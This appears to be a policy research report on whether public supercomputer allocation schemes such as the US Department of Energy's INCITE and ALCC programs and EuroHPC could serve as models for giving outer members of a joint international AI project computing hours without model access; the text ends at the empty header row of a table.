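# Shared supercomputer allocation programs as models for a compute-time tier in a joint AI project

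## What a compute-time tier would offer outer members

A compute-time tier is a class of membership in a joint artificial intelligence (AI) project that grants hours on the project's computers but not access to its most capable models. Researchers have drafted several plans for governments to develop advanced AI together, and these tend to have a core group of states that controls the models and a wider group of outer members that does not. The core states have a reason to keep the models to themselves, because each additional holder is another place the models could be stolen from. They also have a reason to keep the outer members content, because a country that gets nothing may try to build a rival model. Planners could offer outer members a share of the profits, finished AI services, the right to buy chips, or time on the project's computers.

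Offering compute time appeals to the core members because an allocation of hours runs out, while a copied model cannot be taken back. The models an outer member is allowed to run would determine what it could do with its hours.

### Models, weights and what chips do with them

An AI model today is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, change it and study its internals without asking its maker. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The companies that make frontier models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models' answers. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose weights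 anyone may download.

Training is computing that changes a model's weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. The paper is a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The treaty's definition covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from huge general datasets, and all later training. This includes fine-tuning, in which a user trains an existing model a little further, typically on a small body of data, to suit it to a task. Inference, which means running a finished model to get answers, does not change the weights.

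A country with compute time but no frontier weights could do all of this work on its own models or on open-weight ones. It could pre-train a model from scratch if it had enough hours, fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 for its own language, or study how that model works internally. It could not do any of this with the joint project's best model. A country with access through an API (an application programming interface, which lets software send prompts to a hosted model and receive answers) could query the best model the host chooses to offer, but it would have no weights to examine and no machine to run experiments on. The two kinds of access are easy to confuse, and most published proposals offer outer members something much closer to API access.

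### How to measure computing time

Shared supercomputers usually hand out time in GPU-hours or node-hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. A node is one server, which usually holds several GPUs. A common design has eight Nvidia H100s, so one node-hour on it equals eight GPU-hours. An allocation is an award of a fixed amount of time for a fixed period.

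Neither unit tells the reader how much computing gets done, because chips differ in speed. For that, researchers count FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total that goes into a training run is the usual measure of its size. The conversion from time to FLOP is

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

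where peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum in FLOP per second and utilisation is the share of that maximum that a real workload achieves. Utilisation always falls short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Scher and colleagues use 50%, which they call realistic but optimistic.

Sixteen H100s running for a week at 50% utilisation would perform about $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The treaty drafters put an H100's peak at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so one GPU-hour at that utilisation yields about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. Sixteen chips use 2,688 GPU-hours in seven days, or 336 node-hours on eight-chip servers.

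In the drafters' worked example, the same hardware does roughly twice as much computation, reaching $10^{22}$ FLOP in 7.3 days, because they assume 8-bit numbers. These are less precise, but an H100 can process them about twice as fast. An allocation in GPU-hours can therefore mean quite different amounts of training, depending on the chip, the number format and the programmers' skill. On the drafters' assumptions, sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025, used about three times as much computation, which would take the same chips about six years.

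### What the nearest proposals grant and withhold

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes two levels of membership for a European laboratory. The laboratory would be modelled loosely on CERN, the particle physics centre that European states run jointly near Geneva. Full members would get voting rights and access to what the paper calls upper-tier security models. Partial members would get only lower-security work, such as cloud-run products and non-sensitive foundational research. Both would pay, but full members would pay substantially more. The first full members would be EU and European Economic Area states, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Universities and businesses from countries outside the project could still join particular programmes under strict security rules.

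A partial member would have no vote and no access to the most closely guarded models. It would get services that run on servers it doesn't own, probably from private firms, since the blueprint has the laboratory license its closed models to trusted companies instead of serving customers itself. It would also take part in some of the research, which would presumably require computing, but the membership terms don't specify any amount.

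Compute time also appears in the same blueprint, in the chapter on money. The laboratory would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres, and Petropoulos and colleagues suggest renting spare capacity to private customers. Compute time would then be a side source of revenue, and an outer member could not plan a research programme around it, because the hours would become unavailable as soon as the laboratory's own teams wanted the machines.

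Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead uses Intelsat as its model, the international consortium that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) was published as tentative work in progress, but it is unusually specific because it includes a draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states could buy in later.

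Under the draft, every member state would receive influence over the project's decisions, the ability to buy frontier chips (defined as H100s or better), and a share of profits proportional to its investment. Influence would be very uneven, since votes follow equity and the United States would hold 52%. No single member would have usable model weights. If the technique proves feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give a part to each founding member but none to later joiners. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

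The draft offers a separate list of benefits to countries that stay outside the project but remain "in good standing". To qualify, a country must verifiably not have tried to train a model above $10^{27}$ FLOP without permission, and must not have mounted cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It could then buy API access to the models the project chooses to open up, and could trade in AI products. The project would reserve 10% of its equity for all countries in good standing, with half split equally by country and half by population. Each country would also receive promises that nobody would use the project's AI against its sovereignty and that it would get a fair share of newly valuable resources. Under the draft, only members could buy chips or influence decisions. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

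Neither list includes hours on the project's own data centres. The closest benefit is the members' right to buy chips. In one respect this is better than an allocation, because an owner decides what to run and does not have to reapply. Even so, Forethought's proposed organisation would have to approve any member's training run above $10^{27}$ FLOP and check that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

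Only the MIRI proposal offers access to computing as the inducement to join. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence. Its obvious weakness is that countries can refuse to sign. In a post on that problem, MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes to reward countries that join with access to the coalition's computing clusters for "socially beneficial AI applications". Lower-income countries would also get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. The coalition would deny non-members the supervised chips and chipmaking equipment, and ban them from selling AI services to its members.

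The treaty would tightly restrict how members use this computing. Countries would have to keep any cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Training below $10^{22}$ FLOP would need no approval. Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, the trainers would have to report their code, data and estimated FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. The treaty would prohibit training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, or above $10^{23}$ for further training of models that predate it. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. In practice, a joining country would spend most of its hours running existing models and training small ones.

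Under the treaty, parties also "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. A compute-time tier would give outer members computing time without access to the models, and this provision is the closest that any of the three proposals comes to that arrangement.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this precedent. First, the coalition exists to stop frontier development, and its limits apply to the United States and China as well as everyone else. A country that accepts computing hours under those terms is not watching a privileged group train something better, as an outer member of a joint development project would be. Second, the export rules leave a gap because they cover chips only as physical goods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these rules alone would not stop a non-party from renting chips remotely in a member country, under monitoring,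 and they suggest banning such rental as a possible addition. Without a ban, a country could stay out and still get some computing time, which would make computing time a weaker reason to join.

The two treaty drafts also set ceilings a thousandfold apart, at $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP. A compute-time tier would need its own ceiling, or at least a decision to do without one, because a member could use the same cluster hours for harmless small models or save them up for one large run.

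### Where the evidence has to come from

No joint project to build AGI exists, so the compute-time tier is a design option that a future project might adopt.

On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced a joint European laboratory called EFAI (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). Seven European countries are behind it, and it combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is to work on frontier models and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, with initial funding of over €1 billion. That funding is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a European laboratory would need for its first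 three years. EFAI receives computing time as a contribution, whereas a compute-time tier would give it to members with lesser rights.

A smaller venture, Project Tapestry, reverses the usual arrangement by sharing the weights. It is run by a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, which published its first result on 1 September 2026. Four sites trained and tuned common models by exchanging weights, while each site kept its training data local. The participants are organisations in three countries, according to AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* page, and no treaty between governments divides the results. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a partnership of states, which it calls bridge powers, but this is still a proposal.

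The evidence on a compute-time tier comes by analogy from public programs that already ration scarce computing among outside users. The US Department of Energy gives researchers time on the supercomputers at its national laboratories. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with computing that agencies and companies contribute. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states, buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. All three deal mainly with research teams and firms that apply for time for particular projects. An outer member, by contrast, would be a government and would probably expect to be entitled to its hours.

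EuroHPC comes closest on that point because states belong to it and fund it, and the United Kingdom has joined from outside the EU. Petropoulos and colleagues cite the British case as a precedent for admitting non-EU countries to the laboratory they propose. In early 2025 they judged the AI Factories, a European scheme that opens supercomputers to start-ups and academics, valuable for those users but too small and too scattered for frontier development.

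## Three views of what compute time is worth

Researchers disagree about how much an outer member could gain from hours on somebody else's computers. Some think the hours are valuable on their own, because much useful research needs chips but not the best model. Others think that hours spread over many users achieve little, because frontier AI comes from putting chips, money and people in one place. Still others think that researchers need models more than machines, and would include model access in any grant of computing time.

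Most of these writers had national or European programs in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to fit a compute-time tier. They also don't form three rival camps. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, for instance, helped write both a long study of why compute is easy to allocate and a short argument that allocating it is not enough.

### The case for compute time on its own

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute the best candidate for government control among the ingredients of AI. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw dozens of megawatts. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can stop other people from using them. Compute is quantifiable because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. Supply is concentrated, since very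 few companies make the hardware and one of them, TSMC, produces the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. The paper rates compute high on all four properties, but rates a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability.

A compute-time tier depends mainly on excludability, since a host can end an allocation but cannot recall a copied model. Published algorithms are just as hard to control. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, has limited capacity, so time allocated to one user is unavailable to others.

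Sastry and colleagues also suggest that a government could use this control to steer computing towards technologies that reduce risk, such as AI for cyberdefence, so that they arrive before the technologies that create the risk. It could also reserve part of its existing capacity, at subsidised prices, for AI developers in poorer countries, because building data centres there would take years. This second proposal is close to a compute-time tier without the treaty. They add that extra compute helps only people who know how to use it, and that a government would need a way to check who actually received the hours.

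These properties explain why a host would like to give away compute, but not whether the recipient gets anything worth having. The best source on that question is *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024), a study of EuroHPC for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on global risks in Spanish-speaking countries.

Bas and Acelas doubt that EuroHPC will help European companies train frontier models, partly because private firms have much more hardware. In 2024, xAI's cluster of 100,000 chips had about four times the peak speed of Jupiter, the large German machine that EuroHPC was then building, and Meta expected to own about 25 times Jupiter's computing capacity by the end of that year. Even months of exclusive access to Jupiter might have left a company behind, and no company would get that because EuroHPC serves many users. The strongest European developers also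 had little reason to apply. Mistral, for example, already trained on Microsoft's cloud.

That leaves the work that frontier companies don't do. A leading laboratory can pursue only a few lines of research at once, and according to Bas and Acelas it typically works on making its models more capable and on a handful of safety projects. Specialised scientific tools, public services and more speculative safety research get less attention. One of Bas and Acelas's examples is Poro 34B, a language model that a team trained on LUMI, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Finland. It outperformed on Finnish every open model then available, and Finnish has too few speakers to attract much commercial effort.

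On safety, they point to a cluster that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lends to outside researchers. By September 2024 it had supported more than a hundred papers, which had received over 2,000 citations that year. This is evidence that computing time produces safety research that other researchers use, even without a frontier developer's cooperation. It is weaker evidence that the research made any frontier model safer, because citations measure attention.

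The value of an allocation also depends on what the user had before. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. An allocation far too small to interest Mistral could change what such a researcher can study.

Compute time has to be offered in suitable amounts, though. When Bas and Acelas wrote, the smallest request EuroHPC accepted under its AI scheme was 7,000 node-hours on a machine with four Nvidia A100 chips per node, or 28,000 GPU-hours. They compare this with Alpaca, a well-known chat model that Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning one of Meta's open models. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s, or 24 GPU-hours, so EuroHPC's minimum was more than a thousand times larger. A single four-GPU machine would have to run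 nonstop for almost ten months to use that much. Bas and Acelas admit that the comparison is a little unfair, because the final run is only a small part of a project's computing, but they still want the minimum cut to about 200 node-hours.

They also want EuroHPC to drop a rule that limited inference to 10% of an allocation. The rule most affects safety researchers, who spend much of their computing time running existing models to test them or study their internals.

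So the case for offering compute alone rests on two premises besides the host's ability to ration it. Frontier developers must be neglecting some valuable work, and outsiders must be able to do that work with models they can get. Bas and Acelas support the first premise well. They are less committed to the second, because they also ask the EU's AI Office to provide credits for API access, so that evaluators can test models whose owners would never put them on a European supercomputer.

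The formal model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) has the same difficulty. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a frontier laboratory uses 50% of its chips for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. In one scenario, shifting computing early from customers to safety research lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Early safety research helps most because the knowledge it produces protects against all later danger.

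The safety researchers in Gan's model work at the laboratory that builds the dangerous system, and what they learn directly reduces the danger from it. The model therefore looks like a strong argument for giving such researchers more hours soon. An outer member's researchers would have the hours but no access to that system, so their work would have the same effect only if what they learned from weaker models carried over to it.

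### The case for concentrated development

Martinet, Bengio and 27 co-authors wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint of November 2025 for bridge powers, countries with AI talent and computing but not enough of either to build frontier models alone. They have a different worry, that these countries will either buy American or Chinese AI and become dependent on it, or limit their use of foreign AI and fall behind. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

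Their argument for pooling is based on the difference between the cost of using a model and the cost of training one. Inference costs grow with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Training costs the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, and the developer must spend that amount in one concentrated effort. Countries that pool enough computing to cover this fixed cost can all use the resulting model, but if they divide the same computing among themselves, perhaps none of them will have enough to train a frontier model.

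Dividing a cluster among its owners can leave them all with outdated models. Suppose a cluster could train a frontier model in three months, but its owners split it equally among ten members. Each member would need thirty months to train the same model, finishing 27 months later than the undivided cluster would have. If the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold each year, as the Oxford paper assumes, a leading run would by then cost about seven times as much as the one they had copied. Together, the ten members would also have used ten times as much computing as the single run.

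The Oxford blueprint projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. The blueprint acknowledges that its method is rough, and some of the other forecasts it cites are far higher.

They think talent also needs to be concentrated, so they would build fewer core facilities than there are member states, allowing each one to attract a critical mass of researchers. They cite Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but seems to have struggled partly because it lacked enough leading researchers.

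Petropoulos and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the EU's AI Factories. The EU capped computing investment in a single factory at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At the time, OpenAI was building clusters with more than 100,000 of them. Petropoulos and colleagues also criticize the AI Factories for lacking a targeted research strategy and governance designed for highly capable, autonomous systems. More chips would not fix either problem. A scheme that takes applications from many users will mostly support whatever those users propose. The laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues want would choose its own large bets and set aside at least a quarter of its resources for basic research on topics such as how models work internally.

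Politics can make the scattering worse. SwissCore's *What it takes to build AI (giga-)factories* partly attributes the dispersal of the EU's sites to political balancing between member states, and warns that this dispersal may dilute critical mass. An international project would face the same pressure, since every outer member would want a visible share.

In Science|Business, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a European association of AI laboratories, credit CERN's success partly to its physical concentration. Scientists from across Europe spend time there and return home with what they have learned. A researcher who logs in to a supercomputer from another country gets the computation but much less of this exchange. Hoos also helped write the Oxford blueprint, so the two texts are not independent sources. Still, it is plausible that the exchange contributed to CERN's success, and an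 allocation of hours would not reproduce it.

*The European Union's AI Factories*, interface's study of the thirteen factories the EU had selected before October 2025, found them suited to research that trains medium-sized models but insufficient to boost commercial AI across the EU at scale. The EU's answer is five gigafactories, each with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s, for training and running frontier models. In a separate policy brief, interface argues that the EU is overemphasizing the expansion of compute. If that is right, a government can concentrate its chips and still lack most of what a frontier developer needs.

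A compute-time tier rules out frontier development from the start. The argument from fixed costs is hard to answer if an outer member wants a frontier model, but it doesn't show that divided hours are worthless for other work. The thirteen-factory study suggests that they have some use.

The concentration argument is stronger as advice to a government deciding whether to join. A country with its own money, researchers and chips could put them into a partnership that builds models and guarantees members access to those models. An outer member that accepted hours of compute time would still have to import its frontier AI, so it would remain dependent and weak.

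The Oxford writers also see a problem with outer members relying on open-weight models. They accept that some of these trailed the best closed models by only about three months, but licences can forbid particular uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military work. They also expect security agencies to press companies to stop releasing weights as models become more dangerous. Outer members would use their compute hours largely on open-weight models, so those hours would be worth less if good ones were no longer released.

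It is uncertain whether the partnership of equals would work. The Oxford blueprint does not call for matching American or Chinese spending in the near term. It relies on better algorithms and careful choice of research bets, and cites the example of DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier for much less money. It also recommends many small exploratory projects alongside a few very large training runs, so even a concentrated project would have some use for small allocations.

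### The case for compute together with models

In April 2022 the US government was designing what would become NAIRR, and most of the discussion was about how to get chips and data to academics. Writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that chips and data would leave out a large part of what academics needed. They proposed that NAIRR also provide structured access, meaning controlled use of models that stay on someone else's computers.

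Their argument begins with two costs. Training the best models was already beyond most universities. Google's PaLM, then new, had cost an estimated $9 to $17 million, and the computing behind record-setting models had been doubling every 5.7 months. Studying a finished model was absurdly cheap by comparison. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that a published paper on anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 involved at most 10,000 prompts and 10,000 replies of about 20 tokens each, a token being a word or part of a word. At $0.06 per thousand tokens, that is

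$$(10{,}000 \times 20 + 10{,}000 \times 20) \times \frac{\$0.06}{1{,}000} = \$24.$$

They round this up to $100 and multiply by five to allow for a more generous project, which gives a budget of $500. Providing that budget to each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States would have cost about $9.5 million, close to the cost of training a single large model of the time.

The other premises are about developers and academics. Developers have commercial reasons to keep their weights private, and they worry about misuse. Most university groups lack the engineers to run a very large model, so using one through an API is easier for them than installing it. Academics are well placed to scrutinise models, because many of them care more about understanding how a system works than about selling it. If these premises are right, a large grant of chips is the wrong resource for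 a researcher who has no access to the important models.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted NAIRR to build a platform where academics could query models, fine-tune them and examine their internals. Researchers could spend their NAIRR computing budgets there, even on models that ran on a company's own servers. GovAI later made this proposal in a formal submission to the US government, adding that requests for more compute should face a more thorough review. GovAI (2023) likewise recommended that Britain's planned AI Research Resource offer API access to frontier models. GovAI valued a national computing resource partly because academics could use it to scrutinise such models, but thought that access to the models might achieve this more directly.

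Some of this is out of date. The dollar figures come from 2022 and describe very short exchanges, and testing a current model that works on a task for hours takes far more computation. The prediction about access was half right. The leading companies do keep their best weights private, but other developers have released capable open-weight models. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that API prices have been falling fast. A public program adds little if it only provides API access that anyone can buy. It could add much more by arranging access that companies do not sell, such as access to a model's internal states or to an unreleased version.

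The case for that deeper kind of access is strongest in safety research. Elliot Jones, writing for the London think tank Chatham House in 2024, says that a CERN-like body studying the safety of frontier models would need, besides data centres, privileged, structured access to the best models, access to their training data, and other material about their design. Without these, the body would depend on whatever the companies chose to tell it. It would learn about problems late, and it might struggle to recruit researchers who wanted to work on the most capable systems. Some leading companies had promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Jones doubts that voluntary promises are worth much without regulation behind them.

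Anderljung and colleagues expected that persuading developers to share their models would be the hardest part of their plan, because NAIRR had none of its own. A joint project would own both the machines and the models, so it could grant access to both, and offering only compute time would be a choice to withhold the models.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out two ways a joint project could share a model without publishing the weights. The project could give users direct access through an API, or it could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each participating state, which would run the API itself. Sastry and colleagues, including Belfield, had described both options a year earlier and called secure transfer of the weights an extremely challenging problem. A project worried about theft would probably choose direct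 API access.

The security worry also applies to deep access for researchers. Chatham House's Jones reports a concern that people who design tests may need to copy a model, which would expose it to theft or early spread. He adds that some research, including mechanistic interpretability (tracing how a model's internal parts produce its answers), may not need the latest models. An outer member with plenty of compute hours but only open-weight models could do this kind of research.

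### Four questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that existing programs and research can at least partly supply.

One question is whether rationing serves outsiders well. A host can count hours precisely and still give them to the wrong people. This matters because, as Davies and Vipra argue in *Computing Commons* (2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, access to large-scale compute has become critical to who can take part in AI development. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether shared American resources will reach researchers at poorer institutions, and whether those researchers will know how to use them. The same inequalities would exist between states. Two outer members with equal allocations would get very different value from them if one had a hundred experienced engineers and the other had three.

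Another question is whether the allocations are large enough. Bas and Acelas agree with Petropoulos and colleagues that the European programs they examined could not support frontier training, but they disagree about what to compare the allocations with. An allocation can look trivial next to a cluster of 100,000 chips but enormous next to the four GPUs a typical academic has. The answer depends on how many hours the programs award to one project and what a project of that size can train or test.

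The writers also differ over whether safety research needs frontier weights. The case for compute alone is much stronger if methods developed on open-weight models also work on the best closed ones. If dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable systems, outsiders will need some access to those systems, however much compute time they have. They still might not need the weights, because an API might be enough for some work, and controlled access to a model's internal states might be enough for more.

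Finally, a host state might not keep its promise. Compute is easy to grant because the host can cut off a user when the allocation ends, but the host can also do so sooner. For this reason, the Oxford blueprint recommends that its partnership use as few computers in non-member states as possible. It also warns that a foreign provider could read a user's data or tamper with its models. Clare and colleagues warn that states may be reluctant to divert resources to others, and that frontier states may use the resulting dependence to influence the countries they help.

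The pressure to break the promise would grow with the value of the chips. In Gan's model, customers or the developers of stronger models lose every hour that goes to safety research, and an outer member's hours would have to come from the same pool. The core members would feel that loss most when they were racing to finish a new model. A treaty might protect the allocation, since Hoos and Irgens credit CERN's treaty with keeping its funding stable for decades. But CERN's members do not have to give up a military or commercial lead to keep the accelerator running.

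## How the US Department of Energy awards supercomputer time

The US Department of Energy owns Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Both are exascale machines, which can perform more than a billion billion operations a second in the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations use. They can also train AI models, since each Frontier node holds four AMD GPUs and each Aurora node holds six from Intel. The department awards most of the time on the two machines to scientists who compete for it.

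The Department of Energy's largest program for awarding supercomputer time is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). Researchers in any country may apply, so INCITE is a good test of what happens when a host opens its best scientific computers to outsiders. Foreign teams win some time, but not much, and most of the hours for AI go to the department's own laboratories.

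### Four routes to the machines

The INCITE program has the largest share, up to 60% of the node-hours on Frontier and Aurora, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). It is for very large projects that could not run on a less powerful machine. Managers from the two computing centres choose the projects, relying heavily on outside reviewers.

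The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), run by the department's office for advanced computing research (ASCR), serves the department's own interests more directly. The Department of Energy's *Proposal Submission Information* describes it as a program for risky, high-payoff work that relates to the department's mission, responds to national emergencies or brings new researchers to the largest machines. ALCC gets 10% to 30% of each machine's time, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). For the 2026–27 year, the Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* estimates that ALCC will have 20 million node-hours on Frontier, 16 million on Aurora and 1 million on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine with Nvidia chips. A year earlier, the Department of Energy (2025) awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects.

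The directors of the two centres control most of what remains. White (2012), in *INCITE Overview*, gave the split as 60% for INCITE, 30% for ALCC and 10% for the directors. The current figures look similar, since INCITE's 2026 projects hold 37.6 million node-hours on Frontier, a little under twice ALCC's 20 million. Directors can make awards at any time of year and for their centre's own strategic purposes, but these awards are much smaller. A newcomer mainly needs one to collect the test results that an INCITE application requires.

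The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California, by contrast, mostly serves researchers whose work the department already funds or wants to support. These researchers request time once a year, and the department's program managers, who also oversee research grants, have traditionally allocated about 80% of the center's time. ALCC and NERSC's director have allocated the rest. A researcher with no connection to the department's programs has little claim on that 80%, so NERSC's main route is a poor model for admitting outsiders.

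### From proposal to award

Applications for INCITE's 2027 round opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June. Each team had up to 15 pages to explain why its research mattered, what it would achieve and by when, and how many node-hours each step would take. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* tell applicants to expect between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on a machine, for one to three years. A million node-hours equals the use of all of Frontier for a little over four days.

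A request for less than 20% of the usual award may be rejected unless the team needs a large part of the machine for a short time or a feature that only these machines have. At the bottom of the usual range, 20% is 100,000 node-hours, or 400,000 GPU-hours on Frontier. That is about 14 times the EuroHPC minimum that Bas and Acelas considered far too high for most AI researchers.

International panels of scientists, with one panel for each discipline, then judge the proposals. They give the most weight to the likely impact of the research, and also consider scientific merit, whether the methods suit the goal, the team's qualifications and whether the requested hours are reasonable. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility staff describe an additional panel on data and AI for proposals that need one.

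Meanwhile, staff at the two centres check whether the team could actually use the machine. They want measurements from the software the team plans to run, preferably on the problem it plans to solve. One common measurement is strong scaling, which shows how much faster a fixed problem runs on more nodes. In an example from the instructions, a program takes 15,000 minutes on 100 nodes and 600 minutes on 9,600. With 96 times as many nodes it should ideally have finished in 156 minutes, so

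$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{156}{600} \approx 26\%.$$

About three quarters of the larger allocation would be wasted. A team that cannot produce such measurements can first ask a centre's director for a small allocation and use it to make them. AI researchers may need that time more than most, because much AI software is written for Nvidia chips and neither Frontier nor Aurora has any.

An awards committee of the centres' directors, their directors of science, other senior managers and INCITE's program manager makes the final decision. The committee works from the panels' rankings and uses the readiness scores to judge whether a team can make good use of the machine it has requested. It also sets aside 10% of the time for researchers who earned their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same reviews, but the committee considers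 them separately.

Winners also get help from a specialist at the centre who has a background in their field or a related one. A joint AI project could offer its outer members the same help.

Under INCITE's *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, a team with a three-year award must reapply each year and report how much time it has used, how large its jobs were, which milestones it met and what it published. Reviewers can then recommend a different number of hours or none. When the full term ends, the team must submit a new proposal, because INCITE does not grant extensions. An outer member could not easily plan a national research program around such awards.

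### Unused hours and the queue

The centres take hours back from teams that fall behind. Under the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Pullback Policy*, an INCITE project that has used less than 15% of its time by 1 May can lose up to 15% of the remainder. A team that had used only 100,000 of its million node-hours could therefore lose up to 135,000. Argonne's managers discuss each case with the project's leader before deciding. According to insideHPC, ALCC will reclaim a percentage of unused hours on 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027 and give them to other projects.

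This rule keeps expensive machines busy, but it penalises teams that start slowly, which are likely to be the least experienced. If a joint project applied the same rule to states, hours would tend to move from countries with few engineers to countries with many, even if the original shares were equal.

Teams also have to submit their jobs to a queue, where the centres rank large jobs ahead of small ones. Frontier's queue rules have treated a job on at least 60% of the nodes as if it had already waited eight days, and a job on at least 20% as if it had waited four. Jobs on 91 nodes or fewer have had to finish within two hours. The three-hour fine-tuning run behind Alpaca would need only a node or two on Frontier, so the researcher would have to save the partly trained model before the two-hour limit and join the queue again.

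Preferring large jobs makes sense for a machine that the government built to do work no other machine could, but it suits safety researchers poorly because they run many short tests. INCITE's managers may accept a large collection of separate small runs as a single campaign, so a researcher could bundle thousands of tests into one job. That helps a team that can plan a large set of experiments in advance, but not one that needs to see each result before choosing the next test.

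### The 2026 round

INCITE (2025) announced 75 projects for 2026, chosen from 143 proposals. Fourteen of the awards went to early-career researchers. The total appears as 77 in some reports, probably because the project summaries are numbered up to 77, although the file contains only 75.

Applicants requested more than 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris. The summaries in INCITE (2026) add up to 37.6 million node-hours on Frontier, 29.3 million on Aurora and 2.4 million on Polaris. The announcement mentions one more Polaris award, of 210,000 node-hours, that has no summary. That makes about 69.6 million altogether, so

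$$\text{oversubscription} = \frac{141}{69.6} \approx 2.0.$$

Applicants requested two hours for every one available, which is mild competition for some of the world's fastest computers. The ratio probably understates demand because proposals take months to prepare, and the size threshold and readiness test discourage many people who would use the time. New applicants are also slightly less likely to succeed than the totals suggest. Nineteen of the 75 summaries describe renewals, and if the 143 proposals included those, about 45% of new proposals succeeded.

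Applicants requested an average of about 990,000 node-hours per proposal, and winners received an average of about 930,000. This suggests that the committee mostly rejects proposals outright instead of giving every applicant a little, although the winners may have requested more than average. INCITE therefore avoids some of the scattering that Petropoulos and colleagues criticise in Europe's AI Factories, which it can do because nobody is entitled to a share. A committee that had to give every member state something would find it much harder to reject half of them.

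### What the AI projects are for

Machine learning appears in many of the summaries, often as a tool that speeds up a simulation. Ten projects have an AI model as their main product. Together they received about 9.7 million node-hours, or 14% of the total.

| Model | Led from | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|
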